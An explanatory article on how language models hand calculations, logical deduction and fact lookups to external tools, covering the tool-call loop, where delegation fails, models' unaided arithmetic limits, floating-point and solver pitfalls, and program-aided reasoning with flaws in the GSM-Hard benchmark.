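# Delegating calculations, logic and fact lookup from language models to external tools

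## How a model hands a question to a tool

In tool use, a language model passes part of a question to another program and uses the result in its answer. To multiply two eight-digit numbers, for example, a model can produce the digits from its parameters, the numbers set during training, or it can write out the multiplication for a calculator. It can also send a logic puzzle to a solver that applies exact rules, or look up yesterday's exchange rate in a database. Delegation prevents many wrong answers, but it also creates new ways to fail, because the model has to choose the calculation and the calculator only carries it out.

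### The loop between model and tool

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or sometimes a single character. Anthropic says a token is roughly 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a set of university course notes, writes the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it as P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2024) summarises this cycle from a standard textbook. A model that multiplies without a tool generates the digits of its answer in the same way as it generates words.

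Each token a model generates is fed back in as input, so the model can write down intermediate results and build on them. Researchers call this step-by-step reasoning chain of thought. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), a paper on having models write programs, describes the early form, in which the prompt shows a few solved problems with their steps written out and the model lays out its own solution the same way. Later "reasoning" models do this without examples. The steps are still generated text, however, so the arithmetic in them can be wrong.

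A tool is a program outside the model that takes text written by the model and sends text back. Each request from the model is a call, and what the tool sends back is the return. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model writes a structured request and other software carries it out. The model's only information about a tool is a description supplied by the developer, which gives the tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, these descriptions are part of the model's input and count towards its length limit.

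OpenAI (2025) published the raw text format of its open gpt-oss models, which shows each step of a tool call. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model first writes a short note of reasoning that it needs the weather function. It then writes a header naming that function, the argument `{"location":"San Francisco"}`, and a special token that marks a call. The surrounding software stops generation when this token appears, runs the function, and appends the result, `{"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}`, to the text. It then restarts the model on the full text, and the model continues predicting tokens, which may form the answer or another call.

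A code interpreter runs program code, usually Python, and returns whatever the program prints, or an error message. In the set-up of *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), variables also persist from one call to the next, so the model can inspect and extend an earlier computation without starting over.

The idea of handing a question to a tool is older than chat assistants. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2019 reading-comprehension system that generated arithmetic operations and a 2021 system that passed a model's sums to a calculator afterwards. Their own method replaces the calculator with full Python. In 2023 Toolformer taught a model to make its own tool calls, and ReAct alternated written reasoning with actions and their results. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) find in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that most agents are still built on this loop.

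### Five steps, and what goes wrong at each

Delegating a question to a tool takes five steps. The model decides to call the tool, then writes the question in a form the tool can execute. The tool executes it, and the model reads the result and writes the answer.

A model can call a tool it doesn't need, or answer alone when it needs one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured both errors in four small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They put each question to a model ten times without tools and counted a tool as needed if any of the ten answers was wrong. Then they offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. The models' choices did not match this measure of need on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B mostly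 called too often, making needless calls on 38.2 percent of all the problems and skipping needed calls on 3.5 percent. It used the calculator on about 45 percent of the problems it could reliably solve alone. Llama-3.2-3B mostly made the opposite error, skipping the calculator on about 75 percent of the problems where it needed one. The test for need was strict, and a looser one would count some of those skipped calls as harmless.

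The formulation is the expression, program, logical formula or query that the model writes for the tool to run. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a catalogue of tool-use errors that includes invented function names, wrong argument names and arguments of the wrong type. A tool will usually reject these with an error message that the model can act on. Wrong argument values are harder to notice. When a user leaves out a detail that the tool requires, models tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking, and the call then runs without an error. A misformulation is a formulation that the tool runs, or tries to run, but that does not express the user's question.

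Execution can fail even when the formulation is good, for example because the program runs out of time, a software library is missing, the search service is down or the database is out of date. A model's response to a failed call matters as much as the failure. *PruneTIR* (2026) found that solutions ending in a wrong answer had more failed calls, both in number and as a share of all calls. Hard problems probably cause some of the failed calls and some of the wrong answers. But the paper also describes models that could not repair a call within a few turns and kept failing until they reached the turn limit without an answer, and others that stopped checking their work and jumped to a wrong conclusion.

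Reading the return is nearly trivial when it is a single number, but other returns may need to be read together with earlier text. The weather return above gives a temperature of 20 with no unit, so the model has to use the default, Celsius, from the function's description much earlier in the text. A model that reports 20 degrees Fahrenheit for a sunny day in San Francisco has misread the data, even though it called the right function and the data was correct.

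Composing the answer covers the remaining work of reasoning further with the returned value, rounding, handling units and wording the reply. An experiment in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) isolates these last stages fairly well. Models had to work out in text what a piece of code would do. Where a model had miscalculated, the researchers wrote the correct computation in Python themselves, ran it, and gave the model the result along with the sound part of its reasoning. The researchers had therefore handled deciding, formulation and execution. About 58 percent of the errors disappeared (for Gemini 2.5, the count fell from 82 to 36). Some of the remaining errors may be new mistakes made later in the reasoning, but these are still failures to get from a correct result to a correct answer.

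A small model can get fewer answers right when its use of a tool is not limited. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B a calculator for GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with very large numbers substituted in. When the model was free to call the calculator on any problem, it did so on 97 percent of them and its accuracy was 2 percent. When the researchers allowed calls on only 20 percent of the problems, its accuracy was 14 percent.

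### The chance of a correct answer

Suppose the model has made a call. Let F stand for a right formulation, one whose correct result is what the question needs; E for right execution, in which the tool returns that result; and U for right use, in which the model reads the return properly and carries it into the answer. Then

P(correct) = P(F) × P(E | F) × P(U | F, E) + ε

where the vertical bar means "given that". The last term, ε, collects answers that come out right although one of the three failed, either by luck or because the model fell back on its own reasoning. Deciding stands outside the formula: on questions where the model makes no call, its accuracy is simply that of its unaided answers.

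As an invented example, if the three chances are 0.90, 0.98 and 0.95 and no answer is right by luck, the answer is right 84 percent of the time. A flawless tool would raise that by less than two percentage points, while flawless formulations would raise it by more than nine. If a chain needs ten calls to succeed and each does so independently 95 percent of the time, the chain succeeds only 60 percent of the time. Real chains often do better, since a model can retry a call after an error message, but a misformulated call that runs produces no such warning.

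Some designs fix one of the factors in advance. Gao and colleagues take the program's output directly as the answer, so the model doesn't have to read the return and U is certain. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, and their experiment also gives a rough size for ε. Six models wrote Python programs for 40 kinds of algorithmic task. The researchers ran each program, and separately had the model trace the same code in text and state the result. The executed programs were right in 48.84 percent of cases; otherwise the program computed the wrong thing or failed to run. Execution was right and tracing wrong in 33.08 percent of all cases. The reverse happened in only 1.61 percent, so falling back on the model's own tracing could have added at most 1.61 points, and only with perfect knowledge of when to fall back.

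That quantity is small only when answers are hard to guess, and answers in logic benchmarks are easy to guess. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025), a study of models that translate logic problems for a solver, gives the chance level as 50 percent on a benchmark called ProntoQA and 33 percent on two others, ProofWriter and FOLIO. If a solver rejected a fifth of the translations on ProntoQA and the system guessed each time, luck would add ten points to its accuracy. The study calculates overall accuracy by multiplying the share of translations that obey the solver's grammar by the share of those that lead to the correct answer. This division differs from the one between F and E, because broken grammar lowers the first factor and a grammatical translation with the wrong meaning lowers the second, though both are failures of formulation.

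### The bakery problem

Gao and colleagues open with a word problem that shows why the formulation should be a separate factor. A bakery bakes 200 loaves and sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon. A grocery store then returns 6 unsold loaves. How many are left?

A model reasoning step by step in text added 93 and 39 to get 132, then wrote 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. Its arithmetic is correct, but it should have added the 6 returned loaves because they come back to the bakery, which gives 200 − 132 + 6 = 74. A calculator given 200 − 132 − 6 would also return 62 without reporting an error, so it would appear to confirm the wrong answer. In the terms of the formula, E and U hold but F does not.

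The same paper also contains the opposite case, in which the model sets up the problem correctly but miscalculates. Asked for the price of a $140 bag after a 5 percent discount, the model took 95 percent of 140 and correctly got $133. With the price changed to $3,921,772.0722, it again tried to take 95 percent, but wrote 3,730,654.0682. The correct answer is about 3,725,683, so the model was off by nearly $5,000. A calculator would have fixed this error.

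Evaluating the model's own expression exactly distinguishes a calculation error from a formulation error. The model miscalculated if the exact value is the right answer, and it wrote the wrong expression if the exact value matches its own wrong answer. A solution can contain both errors, and *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) counts such cases separately in its study of Countdown puzzles, where the task is to combine given numbers into a target number. A model working without tools made frequent calculation errors on puzzles with three numbers and on puzzles with four. Planning errors, in which the model's expression did not lead to the target, were much more common with four numbers than with three. A calculator removes the arithmetic errors but leaves the planning errors.

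### What the tool can guarantee

The questions that models delegate fall into three kinds, calculation, deduction and lookup, and the tools behind them promise quite different things.

For a calculation, the guarantee covers only the expression or program as written. Gao and colleagues call the interpreter "correct by construction, given the right program", and the bakery example shows how much the answer depends on the program being right.

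For deduction, the model translates the text into formulas or constraints and passes them to a symbolic solver, a tool that uses exact rules to decide whether they can all hold at once and what follows from them. The solver guarantees that its conclusions follow from the premises, but not that the premises are true or match the original text. If the model leaves out a premise that any human reader would take for granted, the solver may correctly report that the conclusion does not follow from the formulas it was given. A solver can also run out of time without reaching an answer.

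A lookup is a call that fetches a stored fact from a search engine, a database or a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. At best, the tool guarantees that what it returns matches an existing record, but that record may be false, outdated or about another person with the same name. Wu and colleagues experiment with tools at two extremes, a calculator and a web search. The calculator is deterministic and its output is unambiguous, so most of the difficulty lies in writing a valid expression. The web search returns up to five results, each with a title, a snippet and an address. The results can be noisy, and even a good query can return five wrong ones, so the model has to judge which of them, if any, answers the question.

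## What models can calculate unaided, and what execution guarantees

How much a calculator helps a model depends on how well the model calculates without one. That varies with the length of the numbers, the operation, and how much the model is allowed to write before answering.

### Tokens and carries

Before a number reaches a model, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes two schemes. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Gemma 3, and apparently Gemini 2.5, use one token per digit. Grouping from the left makes place value harder to track. The thousands digit is first in its token in 1234567 but second in 12345678, so the model has to account for the number's length.

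In one test, frontier models from 2025 added pairs of random numbers, from 1 to 100 digits long, and wrote only the answer. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, so that the digits divided evenly into three-digit tokens. Most of its mistakes were misalignments, in which the answer began like the sum of the two numbers with one of them shifted by a few places. Single-digit tokens don't solve this problem, since the models that use them made more misalignment errors overall.

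Carrying causes the other common mistake. People add on paper from right to left because each column can pass a carry to the next, but a model writes the leftmost digit first. That digit can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 4,445 + 5,554 is 9,999, but 4,445 + 5,555 is 10,000. A model that answers directly therefore has to work out every carry before it writes anything. Bie and colleagues found that carry errors cluster in close columns, those that add up to 9 or 10. The models carried on a 9 or failed to carry on a 10. These errors looked roughly independent. If each close column goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 75-digit addition has about 15 close columns, so an error rate of 1 percent per column would leave 86 percent of such sums correct.

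In long multiplication, a column can contain several products as well as a carry. For 127 × 82, the units column gives 7 × 2 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. The tens column gives 2 × 2 + 7 × 8 + 1 = 61, so we write 1 and carry 6. The hundreds column gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 8 + 6 = 24, so we write 4 and carry 2. The thousands column gives 1 × 8 + 2 = 10, and the product is 10,414. Carries can be much larger than in addition. In 99 × 99, the tens column carries 17, as Bolton, Tilaye and Day show in *Close enough?* (2026). The work also grows quickly with length, since multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products.

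### Inside the model

Researchers study how a model calculates by recording its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Their results suggest that models use a mixture of rough and exact procedures rather than a single algorithm. Bolton and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which models represented numbers as waves of different frequencies. Slow waves encoded the approximate size of an answer, and fast ones encoded remainders, such as whether it was odd or even. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds that work largely independently, and suggests that other mechanisms handle the carries. Bie and colleagues cite work that found several flawed mechanisms running side by side in Llama models, each making the right answer somewhat more likely.

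Wave representations suit addition better than multiplication. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that two numbers represented this way can be added component by component, whereas each component of their product depends on components from across both numbers.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, give the most detailed account of carrying. They had the open model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, 10,000 times over, and trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a chosen quantity from the activations. At a digit near the middle of the answer, a probe read the last digit of the column's sum with 98.6 percent accuracy. The carry was less clear-cut. The activations hold it as a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

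Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11, so at the hundreds column Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

The model behaves as if it rounded down a slightly noisy copy of Φ. The noise has a best-fit standard deviation of about 0.05, so errors are very rare at 1.51 and common near a whole number. The fitted formula gives a 2 percent chance of error at Φ = 0.90 and 42 percent at 0.99, and an error puts the written digit off by one. To test whether Φ controls the output, the researchers pushed activations along the direction that encodes the carry. This changed the digit, and a smaller push was enough when Φ was already near a threshold. They also rebuilt the answers from probe readings.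 Substituting the true carries made 96.0 percent of the digits correct, while substituting the true column sums made only 90.5 percent correct, so the carry is the less accurate part.

Multiplication doesn't follow this pattern. Bolton and colleagues tested five small models on 16,991 products, and when Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two-digit numbers, the noisy-carry curve fitted its results worse than a flat line. When that model got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7 percent of the time, against about 44 percent by chance. Llama and Gemma models of similar size didn't show this effect, so different models may well multiply in different ways. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by 1.1 percent on average, and a person checking whether a result looks plausible will miss most errors of that size.

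Larger models seem to rely less on memorised products. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) compared seven Qwen2.5 models on products up to 99 × 99. In the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, correctness correlated at 0.27 with how often the multiplication appears in a large body of web text. In the largest, with 72 billion, the correlation was 0.04. The share of errors that were off by an exact multiple of ten, up to 100, as happens when people drop a carry, rose from 58 to 90 percent.

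A model's activations can contain much of the information needed to produce the right digit even when it writes the wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B additions of three-digit numbers and trained probes on 800 of them, balanced between right and wrong answers. The probes identified the first digit of the correct sum with over 90 percent accuracy. Because a probe might be doing the addition itself, the researchers checked which layers contained the information. Probes could detect the digits of both numbers in an early layer but the correct result only in late ones, which suggests that the model had computed some of it. The researchers describe this as partial, noisy information that the model fails to turn fully into output.

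Probes of this kind also predicted, with over 90 percent accuracy, whether the model's first digit would be right. Errors were much harder to correct. When a probe flagged a wrong step in a word problem and the model redid it, this fixed at most 11.8 percent of the errors. The evidence comes mostly from one small model and covers addition, with an extra check on subtraction. Nobody has shown that the findings extend to multiplication or division.

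### Accuracy on longer numbers

Accuracy falls steeply as numbers grow. Gemma 4 E2B, one of the small models that Bolton and colleagues tested, got 40 percent of two-digit by two-digit products right and 0.8 percent of three-digit by four-digit ones. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) tested larger models from the Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI families. They predict difficulty from a problem's arithmetic load, its total number of digits multiplied by its number of non-zero digits. For example, 47 × 36 has a load of 16, while 4,000 × 300 has a load of 14 because only two of its seven digits are non-zero. Two five-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 100, and above that load accuracy was often close to zero. The models scored above 99 percent on matched tests of perception, so they had not misread the numbers. Carries predict difficulty less consistently.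 In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer but did not fall steadily as the longest chain of carries grew.

Adding up the intermediate products is a separate weak point. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a network of about 10.6 million parameters that learned to write out problems such as 983 × 43 in steps. In the traces the researchers inspected, it got the single-digit products and the zeros right, but the last line required it to add as many as nine numbers at once, and it solved no complete multi-digit problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in seven much larger models, including GPT-4o Mini and Qwen3 235B. All of them could add up 12 single-digit products, but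 their accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30 products. The paper calls this a hard architectural constraint, which is probably too strong, because newer models have since multiplied nine-digit numbers correctly, and that takes 81 such products by the school method.

Written reasoning makes models much better at multiplication. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight frontier models on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Without extended reasoning, the models still added very well, but none scored above 60 percent in multiplication on a measure of how many leading digits are correct before the first error. Multiplication scores improved only when the models could use many tokens for reasoning, and reasoning models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out hidden tool use in the commercial ones,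 so they treat those scores as an upper bound.

More reasoning does not always help. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested three model families on Number Cookbook, a benchmark with 44 combinations of task and number format. The tasks include arithmetic, comparison and conversion between formats. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for operands within the benchmark's normal length range and for longer ones.

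| Model and setting | Normal lengths | Longer operands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4 | 85.0 |

Gemini 3 used 21.3 times as many tokens per request on the high reasoning setting as on the minimal one (6,247 versus 293). The high setting raised accuracy by 21.6 percentage points on longer operands, with the largest gains on tasks that need a procedure such as carrying, but accuracy fell by 6.1 points on operands of normal length. Ni suggests that further reasoning can introduce new errors into problems the model already handles well. Answer formatting may also have contributed. In the same study, Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored only 26.4 percent on school word problems, which is strangely low for a model of its class.

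The latest models have improved again. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, each model calculates seven products five times each. *are llms any good at mental math* reports average scores from the first run, in May 2025, of 96 percent on 12 × 12, 58 percent on 12,345 × 6,789 and 10 percent on 1,234,567 × 8,901,234. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, while Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10 right. But seven fixed problems are far too few to expose rare failures.

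### The zero-error horizon

To find such failures, Sato checks every problem in order of size. The zero-error horizon is the largest size n such that a model solves all problems up to size n, with a fixed prompt and no randomness in the choice of tokens. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. When instructed to answer with only the integer, GPT-5.2 has a horizon of 126. It got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right, then answered 10,314 for 127 × 82. That is 100 too low, the same error that carrying 5 instead of 6 into the hundreds column would produce.

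The horizons for three other tasks were much shorter. GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 4 characters when telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones, and it failed on 11000. Its horizon for deciding whether parentheses balance was 10 characters, and it judged an 11-character string balanced, which is impossible for a string of odd length. Its horizon for finding the fewest colours a graph needs so that no two linked points share one was 4 points, and it answered three for a five-point graph that needs two.

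A model with high average accuracy can still make errors on relatively small numbers. The Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters both got 98.6 percent of the products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. One weakness of the horizon is that a single error sets it. It also varies with the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B had a horizon of 15 with one wording and made an error at size 13 with another. Sato offers the horizon as a guide to what people can safely entrust to a model, but it covers only the prompt that was tested. Sato notes that the horizon for multiplication may be infinite with a calculator, unless the model fails to call it or mishandles the result.

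### What execution guarantees

If the tool finishes, execution guarantees that the result is correct under the tool's own rules for the formulation as written. It does not guarantee that the formulation expresses the question, as the bakery problem showed, or that the model will use the result. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution on their long additions. It was far more accurate than the models without a tool, and its remaining errors came from sums where it ran no code or copied the result wrongly.

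A tool's rules can also differ from ordinary arithmetic. Most programming languages store decimals as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits, usually 53. One tenth has no finite binary expansion, just as one third has no finite decimal one, so the computer stores the nearest available value. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2` therefore returns 0.30000000000000004, and the test `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` returns False. The difference is too small to affect a shopping bill, but a program that chooses its next step by that test will take the wrong branch. The order of the additions can also change the result, so `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` returns 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` returns 0.6. Python can calculate with exact fractions instead, but only if the model writes code that uses them.

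Rounding rules vary as well. Python's `round(2.5)` returns 2, because Python rounds ties to the nearest even number, whereas most people learned at school to round it up to 3. JavaScript stores ordinary whole numbers in the same format as decimals, with 53 binary digits of precision, so it has to round many whole numbers above 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion. Python's whole numbers have no such limit. The exact product of 987,654,321 and 123,456,789 is 121,932,631,112,635,269, but JavaScript gives 121,932,631,112,635,260. This multiplication was the hardest question in *LLM Mental Math*, and the answer key in the 2025 run contained a value that JavaScript had rounded, so an exactly correct answer would not have matched it.

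Sometimes a tool returns no answer. Patil and colleagues checked their test problems with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, allowing 12 seconds for each. They replaced every problem that timed out or raised an error, which is not an option for someone who needs the answer to a particular problem.

Symbolic solvers have a separate reply for problems they fail to decide. Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft Research, returns "sat" if all the constraints can hold together, "unsat" if they cannot, and "unknown" if, for example, it runs out of time or its methods don't cover the formulas. For some kinds of problem, no solver can always reach a decision. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. A program that treats "unknown" as "unsat" will therefore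 sometimes report that no solution exists when the solver hasn't proved it.

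## Writing the problem as a program

A calculator handles one expression at a time, so the model still has to decide what to calculate next and copy each result into the next step. In two papers from November 2022, the model instead writes its whole solution as a program. The first was *PAL*, by Gao and colleagues, which is the source of the bakery problem. *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), described nearly the same method shortly afterwards.

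### The prompt, the program and the run

The method needs no training. The prompt opens with a few word problems, each followed by a Python program that solves it. Chain-of-thought examples end with the answer, but these end with the program, and the answer appears nowhere in the prompt. After the last example comes the new question. The model continues the pattern by writing a program, the surrounding software runs it, and the result is the answer. For the bakery problem, a program in this style would be:

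```python
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
loaves_left = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
print(loaves_left)
```

Python prints 74. The model never has to subtract 93 from 200, but it does have to put a plus sign before `returned`.

Gao and colleagues tested the method with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. Codex solved 72.0 percent of the problems with programs, 65.6 percent with text reasoning, and 19.7 percent when it had to answer immediately. The gain was larger on counting questions, such as how many vegetables are in a mixed list of food and furniture. On those questions, programs raised accuracy from 73.0 to 96.7 percent.

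Chen, Ma and colleagues give three reasons for moving the work into a program. Models miscalculate with large numbers, cannot reliably solve complicated equations, and are very inefficient at repetition. A model that gets each addition right 90 percent of the time will get a chain of 50 additions right about once in 200 attempts. A program can express the same chain in a few lines. Their results fit these reasons. On a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, programs helped most with equations, repeated steps and combinatorics, and made little difference to plain arithmetic, probability and geometry. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports whose numbers often run into the millions, programs raised Codex's accuracy from 40.4 to 64.5 percent.

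Exact arithmetic may not fully explain why programs do better. When Chen, Ma and colleagues used a calculator to correct the equations in Codex's text solutions, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 63.1 to 65.4 percent, while programs reached 71.6. They blame the correction software, which had to find the equations in free text and missed many of them. But the way a program is written also matters. In both studies, accuracy fell from about 72 to about 60 percent when the example programs used single letters in place of names like `sold_morning`. Variable names make no difference to the Python interpreter, so the model must have formulated the problems less well. Asking for the whole calculation in a single expression lowered accuracy even more, to 47.8 percent in one study and 45.8 in the other. Writing a program with one named quantity per line seems to help the model in much the same way as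 written reasoning does.

The program helps little unless an interpreter runs it. Gao and colleagues also had Codex write the program and then state the result itself, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 23.2 percent. This was a hard test, because the model had to give the result straight after the code, with no room to write down intermediate values.

When an external tool runs the program, most of the remaining errors are mistakes in how the model formulated the problem. Chen, Ma and colleagues examined 198 failures on questions about financial tables and text. In 47 percent the program contained wrong values, in 33 percent the logic was wrong, and in 15 percent both were. They judged the last 5 percent to be correct answers that the benchmark had marked wrong. Stronger models make fewer such mistakes, but at the time they still benefited from writing programs, which raised GPT-4's score from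 92.0 to 97.2 percent on GSM8K and from 58.2 to 74.0 percent on FinQA.

### GSM-Hard and its reference answers

About half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, which hides weak arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore built GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex's accuracy fell from 65.6 percent on GSM8K to 23.1 percent on GSM-Hard when it reasoned in text, and from 72.0 to 61.2 percent when it wrote programs.

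Large numbers could hurt text reasoning by causing miscalculations or by confusing the model about what to calculate. To find out which, the researchers compared 25 pairs of text solutions, each pair answering the same question once with small numbers and once with large ones. In 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical, so the arithmetic was probably at fault. They describe the other nine as close paraphrases, but in one that they print, the reasoning changed. With small numbers, the model correctly took $2 off each of three baskets of food. With a large number in the question, it subtracted 18 × 2 instead of 3 × 2, an error that a calculator would not have fixed.

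The smaller drop, from 72.0 to 61.2 percent, needs a different explanation, because Python adds seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones. Either Codex wrote worse programs when the questions contained large numbers, or some of the reference answers are wrong.

Working out 1,319 new answers by hand would have been expensive, so the researchers took programs that had solved the original questions, put in the new numbers and ran them again. Where Codex's first program had failed, they sampled more until one gave the right answer to the original question. They worked out the last 50 answers by hand. They checked 25 of the programs and found them all correct. But a program that solves the original question can still get the new one wrong, for example if it contains a figure that the model calculated from the old number.

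Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning*, looked at the first 50 GSM-Hard questions that their model had apparently got wrong. In 25 of them, the reference answer was wrong because the code behind it still contained old values. The error rate for all of GSM-Hard should be lower, since questions with faulty answers are more likely to be counted as failures. The model failed on 36.7 percent of the set under the scoring used for this estimate, so if the sample is typical of those failures, about 18 percent of all the reference answers are wrong. For comparison, *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 problems from the original GSM8K test set.

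Other reference answers are calculated correctly but make no sense. One GSM-Hard question describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and asks how many are yellow. An exact calculation gives −46,593,607. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that their model often rounded fractions or dropped minus signs to get a sensible answer, which was marked wrong. When they scored the raw calculation instead, the model's accuracy rose from 54.8 to 63.3 percent. Liao, Luo and colleagues describe the same problem in *MARIO* (2024), where a model did not give a negative number of cups as its answer, and they advise against using GSM-Hard until someone corrects it.

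The flaws in GSM-Hard favour a method that prints whatever its program returns, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points between programs and text. The individual scores are less trustworthy than the gap, as are those in the calculator experiment by Wu and colleagues, which also used GSM-Hard. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a newer alternative, GSM8K-IRL, which replaces round numbers with realistic ones, such as $19.89 for $20, and sets the problems in adult workplaces. It also has errors, mainly from rounding, and 155 of its 7,473 training problems have suspect answers.

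### Several runs instead of one

If the result of a single program isn't returned to the model, the program has to do every step needed to reach the answer. Chen, Ma and colleagues had this problem with a question about when two trains meet. The program correctly returned 2.05, the number of hours after 11 a.m., but the answer options were clock times. For such questions, they gave the result back to the model, which converted 2.05 hours to two hours and three minutes in text and chose the matching time.

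Later systems repeat this exchange as often as the problem requires. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes each turn as new reasoning and code based on the question and all earlier reasoning, code and outputs. The model can change its approach if a run raises an error or returns an absurd value, but it now also has to interpret each output correctly.

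Liao and colleagues trained an early model of this kind, which mixed written analysis with up to eight code snippets per problem. They compared it with ToRA-Code, a model of the same size whose training solutions were mostly code. ToRA-Code was slightly better on GSM8K (72.6 against 70.1 percent), but the mixed format scored higher on harder material: 38.2 against 23.9 percent on Chinese university entrance questions, and 21.7 against 4.8 percent on university science problems. The two models also had different starting points and training data, so these gains can't be attributed to the format alone.

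The content of the extra turns seems to matter more than their number. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on symbolic puzzles and had another model label their solutions. The best, Qwen3-8B, solved 66.5 percent of the puzzles. It checked intermediate results in at least 96 percent of its solutions, and in 44 percent it abandoned a failed approach and tried another. The other two solved 36.2 and 10.3 percent and changed approach in only 9 and 7 percent of their solutions, but the three models also differ in many other ways. When the researchers trained models on solutions rich in such behaviour, two improved and Qwen3-8B got worse. In Lin and Xu (2025), *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, a change to the training reward mechanism raised the average number of code runs per competition problem from 1.3 to 3.3, with no significant change in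 accuracy.

### Calculator or algorithm

A model can reason through a problem in text and send only the arithmetic to a Python interpreter. It can also use the interpreter to run an algorithm that it could not carry out in text, such as a search through thousands of cases.

One solution that Lin and Xu print combines text reasoning with an algorithm. The problem concerns polygons with m sides of one length and n sides of another, whose corners all lie on a circle with a radius equal to the sum of the two lengths. It asks how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, allow such a polygon. The model first reduced the geometry to an equation in one unknown, which gave it something to program. It then wrote a program that went through all 10,000 pairs and checked whether the larger side of the equation at one end of an interval became the smaller side at the other end, which proves that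 there is a solution in between. The program counted 940 pairs, which the model gave as its answer. Without the program, the model would have had to check thousands of equations in text. However, a program like this can miss valid pairs, because an equation with two solutions inside the interval can have the same side larger at both ends.

*Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models often fail because they choose the wrong way to use a tool. In one example, the problem was to calculate 1000! ÷ (800! × 2!), where 1000! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Giving the whole expression to Python caused an overflow error, but cancelling the common factors by hand first worked. In another, the problem was to find the first ten-digit prime number in the decimals of π. One attempt failed because the model tested blocks of digits in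 separate calls until it ran out of space. In a successful attempt, the model wrote a loop and found 5926535897.

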